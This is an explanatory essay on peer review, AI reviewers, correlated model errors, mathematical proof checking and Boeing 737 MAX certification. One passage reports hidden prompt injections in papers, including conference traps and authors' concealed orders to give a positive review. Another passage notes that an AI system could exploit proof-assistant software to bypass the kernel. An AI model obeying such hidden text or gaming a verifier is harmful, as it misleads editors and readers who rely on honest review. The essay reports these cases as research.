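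The 4.63 percent difference is small, and it is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Papers that share a technique may also look similar partly because they all describe it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation, and they call their results for the latest generation of AI preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use it. Both findings could be right, because each paper may contain something new while the papers together cover fewer topics.

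### Could AI vary its advice?

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do, or that they are exploring every possible solution when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. A tool's builders must decide which sources it searches and how it ranks results, and its users may adopt those decisions without noticing. Palmer's stain had a similar effect without any AI, because he thought he was looking for bacteria but his method could hardly have shown him these ones.

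Messeri and Crockett feared that whole fields would work in a single way. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin built a simulation to find out when that would do harm (*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, 2026). In it, 100 researchers each have a strategy of 20 yes-or-no choices, and how well one choice works can depend on the others. An AI system can advise on ten of these choices. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, asks the AI or experiments alone, and keeps any change that helps. The basic AI's advice to everyone is to copy those ten choices from whoever is currently doing best.

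This AI reduced the variety of strategies by 25 percent on average. It still improved the final results when its ten choices were only loosely linked to the other ten, researchers consulted it only moderately, and they could explore few choices by themselves. Otherwise it often failed to help or made results worse. Groups with broader skills tended to improve faster at first but end up worse off than without AI, because everyone had settled too early on the same approach. When the choices were closely linked, researchers also wasted time on advice that suited the leader's strategy but not their own.

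AI doesn't have to give everyone the same advice. A system that saw 100 researchers on method A could tell 30 of them to try B, which might divide the effort more reliably than a prize would. Fazelpour and colleagues tried two ways of varying the advice. Choosing at random among the top tenth of strategies helped only when the choices the AI advised on could be separated from the rest. Suggesting the single change that would most improve each researcher's own strategy helped in many more conditions. At low levels of AI use, this second method also kept as much variety as there was without AI, or slightly more. The gains were larger when researchers spent more of their own effort on the choices the AI could not advise on.

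The tailored advice worked so well partly because the simulated AI had access to each researcher's whole strategy and could predict exactly what a change would do. In a test where it was sometimes wrong, the results were only slightly worse. But real researchers rarely write down everything that matters about how they work, and real AI systems may not be good at thinking of alternatives. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew the conclusion in their title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, from a large evaluation that involved working scientists.

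The simulated researchers could also see at once whether a suggestion had made things better. Ulcer doctors had a much less reliable signal. Reducing acid relieved their patients' symptoms, so the treatment appeared to work. Gastroenterologists did not widely report until the late 1970s that the symptoms came back whenever patients stopped treatment.

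## Peer review and the errors it misses

Today a study like Palmer's would usually go through peer review. A journal editor sends the paper to two or three specialists, who read it separately, list its faults and advise whether to publish it, reject it or ask for changes. One of them might point out that the stain was unsuitable. Because no editor understands every paper, peer review spreads the checking over a whole field, much as programmers check one another's code. Each reviewer sees only a few papers.

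### Planted errors

Errors that reviewers miss are hard to count, because nobody has a full list of the errors in an ordinary paper. Several researchers got around this by planting errors themselves.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a clinical trial in which a heart drug, propranolol, seemed to relieve migraines. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the write-up and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, 203 of whom returned a review. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors on average. The 15 who wanted to publish the paper found 17 percent, compared with 39 percent for the 117 who wanted to reject it. About two thirds of the reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

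In the same year Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 replies. The reviewers found two on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no real difference to how many weaknesses they found.

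Training barely helped either. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Just after the training, the trained groups found about one more major error than the untrained group, but six months later the training had no clear benefit.

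Across three experiments, a reviewer found roughly three in ten major errors. Some were much easier to find than others. In Schroter's trial, reviewers most often noticed that the researchers had not divided patients between treatments fairly. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not.

These figures may understate what reviewers can see. One of the *BMJ* reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely. A reviewer who only has to advise on publication can reasonably stop there, but someone who has to repair the work or decide whether to rely on part of it needs the full list. Reviewers also miss a lot in unaltered papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research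 Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real clinical trials.

### Two committees, the same papers

Another way to test reviewers is to have two groups judge the same work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this in 2014. (Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers as journals do.) The chairs gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. Each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

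The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that reviewing was about as arbitrary as before. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee picked out 29 for special attention and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous decision can be a poor guide to what another committee would decide.

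Most of these disagreements were probably about whether a paper was interesting enough, not whether it was wrong. The 2021 conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Only four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because others judged them fatally flawed, but under the usual rules the conference would have published those four.

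To separate opinion from shared judgement, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part that all the paper's reviewers shared, a part due to how harsh that reviewer generally was, and a remainder. After removing the effect of harshness, they found that about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' individual opinions.

They also warn that reviewers can be consistent and still be wrong. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. If reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that an unusual paper has a chance of being accepted somewhere. Research on bacteria and ulcers might have benefited from such disagreement.

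### What reviewers do and what they cannot see

Peer review also filters out weak work, which reviewers seem to recognise better than strong work. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of 414 accepted conference papers and their later citation counts. Among the rejected papers, however, lower scores went with fewer citations.

Reviewers also make papers clearer. Researchers who compared successive drafts of 93 clinical trial reports found that reviewers had asked for fairly few changes, but that most of those changes helped, for instance by explaining how the trial had assigned patients to treatments. Authors who expect criticism may also check their own work more carefully, although experiments with planted errors can't measure that. Heidari and Mohseni see peer review as a test of whether other people can understand a contribution and whether it matters to its intended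 community. A reviewer could judge both well and still overlook a wrong number in a table.

Referees of very long mathematical proofs have found that reading has its limits even when everything is in the paper. In most sciences, much of what could go wrong isn't in the paper. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiment, and they often don't see the raw data or the software.

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist in California, published the structure of a protein that carries molecules across a bacterium's membrane. His group later published several related structures in leading journals. In 2006 two researchers in Switzerland published the structure of a similar protein that looked very different. Chang went back to his data and found that a program his group used had swapped two columns of numbers, which had inverted the structures. He and his colleagues retracted five papers. The reviewers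 could not have seen the fault in the manuscripts, and the group's later papers could not expose it because they relied on the same program.

Replication can also expose unsound results in papers that contain no obvious mistake. For example, a small sample can produce a significant result by chance, leaving no error for a reviewer to catch. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repetitions did.

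### How much another reviewer adds

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) describes science as a network whose members evaluate one another, so that a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. It will do so less often if the two checks tend to miss the same things.

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 0.3 chance of catching a given error, which is roughly what the experiments suggest. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 0.66. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is still 0.3.

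Most groups of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all errors lie within the reviewers' shared expertise, where each reviewer independently has a 0.6 chance of catching an error, and half lie outside it, where no reviewer catches any. Each reviewer still catches 0.3 of all errors. Three reviewers together catch 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 of the errors within their expertise and none of the rest, or 0.47 of all errors.

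| How the reviewers' blind spots are related | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Half of errors invisible to everyone | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Every blind spot shared | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle case, an editor who keeps adding similar reviewers soon catches almost no additional errors. Replacing one of the three with someone who has the opposite strengths would work better. If the newcomer catches 0.6 of the errors the others can't see and none of the rest, the three would together catch 0.84 of the first half and 0.6 of the second, or 0.72 overall. That is more than three independent reviewers would catch, even though the newcomer is no better individually than the person they replaced. A medical journal that already has two cardiologists reading a paper should probably ask a statistician next.

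Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a fatal flaw in a sound paper, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three independent reviewers will do so. Someone still has to understand the paper well enough to work out which objections are right.

### AI reviewers

Journals and conferences have trouble finding enough reviewers. NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions in 2021 and needed more than 8,000 reviewers, none of them paid. Unsurprisingly, some reviewers have handed the work to chatbots.

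Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text of reviews at several AI conferences soon after ChatGPT appeared. The share has probably grown since then. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and classified 21 percent as entirely AI-written. Detection software makes mistakes, and Pangram has a commercial interest, but even half that percentage would be substantial.

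Conferences have begun to enforce rules about this. For its 2026 meeting, ICML, a third machine-learning conference, had some reviewers agree not to use language models. The organisers then hid instructions in the papers that human readers would not notice but that would lead a chatbot to put certain phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. The trick works only on people who give a chatbot the whole file and paste in what it writes, so it probably missed more careful rule-breakers.

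Authors have used hidden text too. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding 17 papers with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only a positive review. Such an instruction could mislead every AI reviewer of a paper but wouldn't affect a person who reads the paper themselves.

AI can also help people write better reviews. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR. An AI system sent some reviewers private suggestions when their comments were vague, rude or seemed to misunderstand the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 percent changed their reviews, and evaluators generally found the new versions more informative. The trial did not test whether reviewers found more of a paper's errors.

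AI models did poorly in early tests of finding errors in papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of these errors, and only about 6 percent of the problems it reported were on the list. Later that year, in *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues got much better results with a checker based on GPT-5, a newer model. It looked for clear-cut mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Most were minor, but all were in papers that had passed human review.

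The best reason to use AI reviewers is that they could catch errors human reviewers miss. They can check every equation in a long appendix without getting bored, and they cost little enough to use on every paper. A model that found no more errors than a person would still be useful if it found different ones.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a second AI reviewer may help less. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how far language models share their mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much they agree beyond that. Their score is

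(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1 percent more, so they would agree on 65 percent. If they actually agree on 83 percent, their score is 0.18 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.51. A score of zero would mean they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

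Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of this pattern.

The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. A journal that used AI to review AI-written papers could have the same problem, since the reviewer might approve errors it would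 have made itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for more models. The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they had neither in common. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Using both as reviewers would add little to using one.

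Kim and colleagues also found that an AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. When a better model is right about something the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the right answer as a mistake. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use weaker but trusted AI systems to check the work of stronger ones.

They also simulated companies that use AI to choose job applicants. Each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 companies chose independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected, but applicants effectively had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

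These numbers don't apply directly to peer review. Most come from multiple-choice tests of older models. If a test's answer key is wrong, good models that give the true answer are also counted as sharing a mistake, which may account for some of the pattern. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second AI reviewer will miss what the first one missed. Neither team compared the models with human reviewers, who often have the same training as one another and may also share many blind spots.

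Still, the results are a reason for editors to combine AI with people instead of relying on several AI models. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that AI should openly check statistics, code and references, while a human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, evaluates the central argument and takes responsibility for the recommendation. AI would then check the parts that people are most likely to skim. The human reviewer should probably read the paper before seeing the AI's report, because someone who starts with the report may not look for errors where the AI found none. Editors could test different arrangements by planting errors in papers, as the *BMJ* did, and counting how many both the person and the AI miss.

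## A mathematical proof spread over hundreds of papers

A reviewer of a medical trial has to take the data on trust, but a mathematical proof is supposed to be complete on the page, so anyone with the right training can check it. Very long proofs are difficult to check. The longest is probably the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which more than 100 mathematicians wrote in pieces over about thirty years. Very few people now know how the pieces fit together, and this happened without AI taking over anyone's work.

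A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, 24 rotations leave a cube looking the same, and doing any two of them in a row has the same effect as another of the 24. Some groups break down into smaller ones. Mathematicians call a group simple if it doesn't, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, rather as primes are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is one of these:

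- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, made up of the ways to rearrange five or more objects with an even number of swaps
- a group of Lie type, most easily pictured as matrices whose entries come from a finite number system
- one of 26 sporadic groups that fit none of these families, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

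The hard part is proving that the list is complete. Remmert and Waldecker report in *Big mathematics*, their history of the project, that the original proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in about 500 articles.

### Gorenstein's plan

Mathematicians had no overall strategy for the proof until June 1972, when Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University presented one in Chicago. He proposed assuming that the theorem is false, so that some simple group is missing from the list, and studying the smallest such group. Any smaller simple group inside it must already be on the list, which greatly narrows down what the missing group can look like. Gorenstein divided the possibilities into cases, and the aim in each was to show that the group either could not exist or was already on the list. He explained which cases published papers already covered, which were open, and where he expected trouble.

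People who were there told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had looked good but completely unrealistic. Within about four years, many of them thought the proof was nearly finished. Gorenstein handed out cases, kept track of progress and persuaded people to join. A young mathematician could take on one case without mastering the rest. The group also met often, at conferences and year-long programmes.

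Remmert and Waldecker think that a proof of this kind needs at least one person who has the whole picture in mind, and that Gorenstein was that person until he died in 1992. Their view qualifies the idea that a group can understand something when none of its members has the whole picture. But Gorenstein's overview of the proof doesn't mean he had checked every case.

### The missing case

It is hard to say when the proof was finished. Michael Aschbacher, who had done more than almost anyone to speed it up, wrote in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that, as far as he could reconstruct, it was completed in the summer of 1980. He noted that at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein declared the proof finished in 1981, while *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) dates the announcement to 1983.

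In fact, one of the main cases, the "quasithin" groups, was still open. These groups are too small, in a technical sense, for the general methods to work. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them but had not finished or published it. Specialists later realised that the case needed much more work, which Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did in two volumes published in 2004.

The announcement seems to have gone wrong somewhere in a chain of trust like the one Hardwig described. Most contributors knew their own cases and had good reason to believe that a competent colleague had dealt with this one. Peer review gave no protection because nobody had submitted the paper on this case. Even a good coordinator may not help if the plan lists a case as assigned and nobody asks to see the result.

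The original proof had at least one other gap, a smaller case it had left out, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FormaTheoria*). Neither repair turned up a new simple group, so the list of simple groups did not change. But mathematicians relied on the theorem for about twenty years before it had been proved.

### Writing the proof again

Gorenstein worried that the argument would be lost in old journals. In 1982 he and Richard Lyons recruited Solomon to help write a "second-generation" proof, a single series of books that would start from a short list of background results. They hoped to cut the proof from 15,000 pages to 3,000 or 4,000.

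The first six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005, and then none came out for more than a decade. In a 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon announced the seventh volume and hoped to finish all twelve by 2023. By 2020 he expected more than twelve volumes, with the last in 2025, according to an email cited in *Quantitative characterization of finite simple groups* (2023). One family of cases that Lyons (2019) had assigned to a single volume took two. The second of these, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10* (Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon, 2023), runs to 570 pages. In 2025 Lyons and Solomon were still proving results for a forthcoming volume, so the series has missed both dates.

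Few people are able to finish it. In 2015 Scientific American reported that Smith, Aschbacher, Lyons and Solomon, then aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. Even Solomon didn't know of anyone who had read all of it. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. The four had published a 350-page outline in 2011, partly to help others start learning the proof.

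Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, was one of the few younger mathematicians to join the second-generation project. Many others considered the theorem proved and wanted to work on something new, as Strevens's account of the reward for being first would predict. Solomon complained that most people now treat the theorem as a black box.

In his talk *All About the CFSG*, Solomon (2017) quoted a referee's warning that soon nobody would understand the proof. He answered that understanding a proof requires less than checking every line. That seems right, and it is why a small group can preserve an understanding of such a proof. He added that he and Lyons were still finding small gaps. If the people who can find such gaps stop looking, the proof will appear more settled than it is.

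The new books do more to renew the proof than to check it independently. Much of the writing is by people who worked on the original, and the series cites Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin case instead of proving it again. A separate project led by Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth would be a better check, because it would use a different method to prove about half of the result, including the quasithin case.

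### Kepler's oranges

The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture knew exactly what they had not checked, unlike the mathematicians working on the classification, who thought they had checked something they hadn't. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data, because a computer had to rule out thousands of possible arrangements.

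The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a team of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on it. They picked out many claims, some of which took weeks to check, and every one held up. After about four years, the head of the team reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct. They based this judgement on the sample of claims they had checked. They could not certify all the computer calculations, and they had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the written part of the proof in 2005.

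Hales wanted more than 99 percent certainty, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to have a computer check the entire proof, both text and calculations. The project succeeded in 2014. Nie and colleagues put the effort at eleven years, about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code.

### How a computer checks a proof

To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write only that if *n* = 2*a* and *m* = 2*b*, then *n* + *m* = 2(*a* + *b*). A formal proof must also define "even", use the definition to get *a* and *b*, cite the rule that turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*), and use the definition again to conclude that the sum is even.

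People write such proofs in a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, which can fill in routine steps. A small program at its core, the kernel, then checks whether the completed proof establishes the statement, given the definitions and earlier results, and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so mathematicians can also use it on proofs written by AI. The kernel also rejects a proof by cases if a case is missing, so it would have exposed the quasithin gap.

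Mathematicians must still trust the kernel, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. But a kernel is short enough for specialists to examine, and other people can write separate programs to recheck the same proof. Testa (2026) said in a March talk, *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, that Lean's kernel had no known bug of this kind. He was more worried about the software around it, which an AI system might exploit to skip the kernel or slip in a new assumption.

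Every formal proof also rests on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list shows whether someone has left a placeholder where part of the proof should be.

The greatest risk may be that the computer has proved the wrong statement. The kernel can't check whether τ means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 using natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem containing a minus sign may therefore mean something unexpected. Flyspeck's members proved one part in a different proof assistant, so they also had to make sure that both programs were using the same statement.

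The main advantage of the method is that reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. A mathematician can check in an afternoon that the formal version of Kepler's conjecture is about packing balls. The statement of the classification would take more care to check, because only a specialist can define many of the groups on its list.

### Confirmed but not explained

When the kernel accepts a proof, people learn that the statement is true, but not why. They are in much the same position as the nurse who learned from the pharmacist what caused the bleeding. The kernel's acceptance wouldn't help anyone work out whether Kepler's answer would change for slightly squashed balls.

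Writing a formal proof, however, can teach people a great deal. Hales rewrote his argument as a book to guide the Flyspeck team, and the book is more orderly than the original proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his difficult theorems because he was not quite sure of the proof. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists worked on it, and Scholze said afterwards that their questions had helped him understand what made his argument work. The benefit came from people having to explain the proof to one another, so it might disappear if AI wrote the formal proof.

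AI is already doing some of this for the classification. Nie and colleagues built a system of AI agents that reads the old papers, translates their results into Lean and proves them. In about seven months it produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. People gave it three sources, and it identified twelve more that it needed, which made up about two thirds of the pages it consulted. It also found missing hypotheses and an indexing error in the literature. So far it has reached the Bender–Suzuki theorem of 1968. Most of the classification, including the quasithin case, remains to be done.

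The system's translations needed checking too. In one part of the project, reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections after first review, although Lean had found nothing wrong with them. Testa, who also worked on the project, criticised recent AI-written formal proofs in general as verbose and hard to maintain. If AI agents finish the classification, mathematicians could be surer than ever that it is correct while even fewer of them understand the proof. Heidari and Mohseni would record such a result as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it.

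### A strategy people can follow

Mathematicians can rely on a computer without giving up on understanding. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using 1,200 hours of computer time, and many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check it by hand. But its strategy is fairly easy to explain, and like Gorenstein's it starts by supposing there is a smallest counterexample.

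Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, shrinking that country to a point gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for it. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a country with only three neighbours.

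Every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours, so it would be enough to deal with each number up to five in this way. The case of four neighbours takes a little more work, and the case of five is the hard one. Alfred Kempe thought he had solved it in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in his proof eleven years later. Appel and Haken replaced the single country with a list of well over a thousand small clusters of countries. They showed that every counterexample contains at least one of the clusters, and used a computer to show that the smallest counterexample can't contain any of them.

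Nobody can give an illuminating reason why each cluster works, but people who know the strategy can say what the computer had to show and why that would be enough. They can also build on the strategy. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and gave up. They used the same strategy to write their own proof, with only 633 clusters. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof based on their version.

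## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 2010s, specialists at Boeing each understood part of a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX, but the danger came from how the parts worked together. Two of the airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft in March 2017. Three official inquiries later examined the records. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US board that investigates air accidents, covers how Boeing expected pilots to react. The longest report is the House Committee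 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements about motives therefore need more caution than the documents it quotes.

### What MCAS did

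In 2011 Boeing needed a more fuel-efficient 737 quickly, to compete with a new Airbus. It put larger engines on the existing design and mounted them further forward and higher up, because the 737 sits close to the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. In certain tight turns at high speed, pilots pulling back on the control column could feel the resistance weaken, which FAA rules do not allow.

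Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the angle still seemed too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

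The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second instrument also detected the strong acceleration of a tight turn. Then test flights showed that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the acceleration condition, because a slow stall involves no strong acceleration. Each change was a sensible response to a problem, but together they allowed one faulty sensor to repeatedly move the stabiliser four times as far.

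### The analysis that stayed behind

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's analysts assessed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of either later revision, because Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, according to the NTSB, and Boeing concluded that its hazard rating did not need to change.

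Boeing had also analysed how failures might combine across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it looked only at the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Analysts had already rated this case catastrophic, so MCAS could not make the rating any worse, and they did not repeat the analysis. The analysis therefore never covered what MCAS would do if just one sensor failed, which is much more likely.

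Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. Test pilots know which fault is coming, and a NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a fault. The House Committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

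Boeing used the more serious rating "hazardous" for a wider range of manoeuvres. The probability of a failure with that rating must be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in that range at the time, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. The review team thought the FAA had meant the 1-in-1,000 figure for choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

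In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done and watched how pilots responded. They left out the most important complication, a faulty sensor, which might cause this movement and would also have set off several other warnings for the pilots to make sense of at the same time.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

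A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The FAA responded to the crash by telling pilots to follow this procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

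On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. During the flight, the left sensor gave a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots discussed cutting power to the stabiliser motor and apparently did so, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Turning the stabiliser by hand gets harder as speed increases, and the hand wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force when the review team tried it. The pilots seem to have switched the power back on shortly before MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

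### Who knew what

Before the first crash, many people knew something about MCAS:

| Group | What they knew | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Some Boeing engineers | One bad sensor or repeated activation might be dangerous | A thorough investigation of their concerns |
| Boeing's safety analysts | MCAS could activate when it should not | How pilots would react to all the warnings at once |
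| Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX | He had approved the design | That MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| FAA certification engineers | MCAS existed, at least in some cases | Key details of its inputs and limits |
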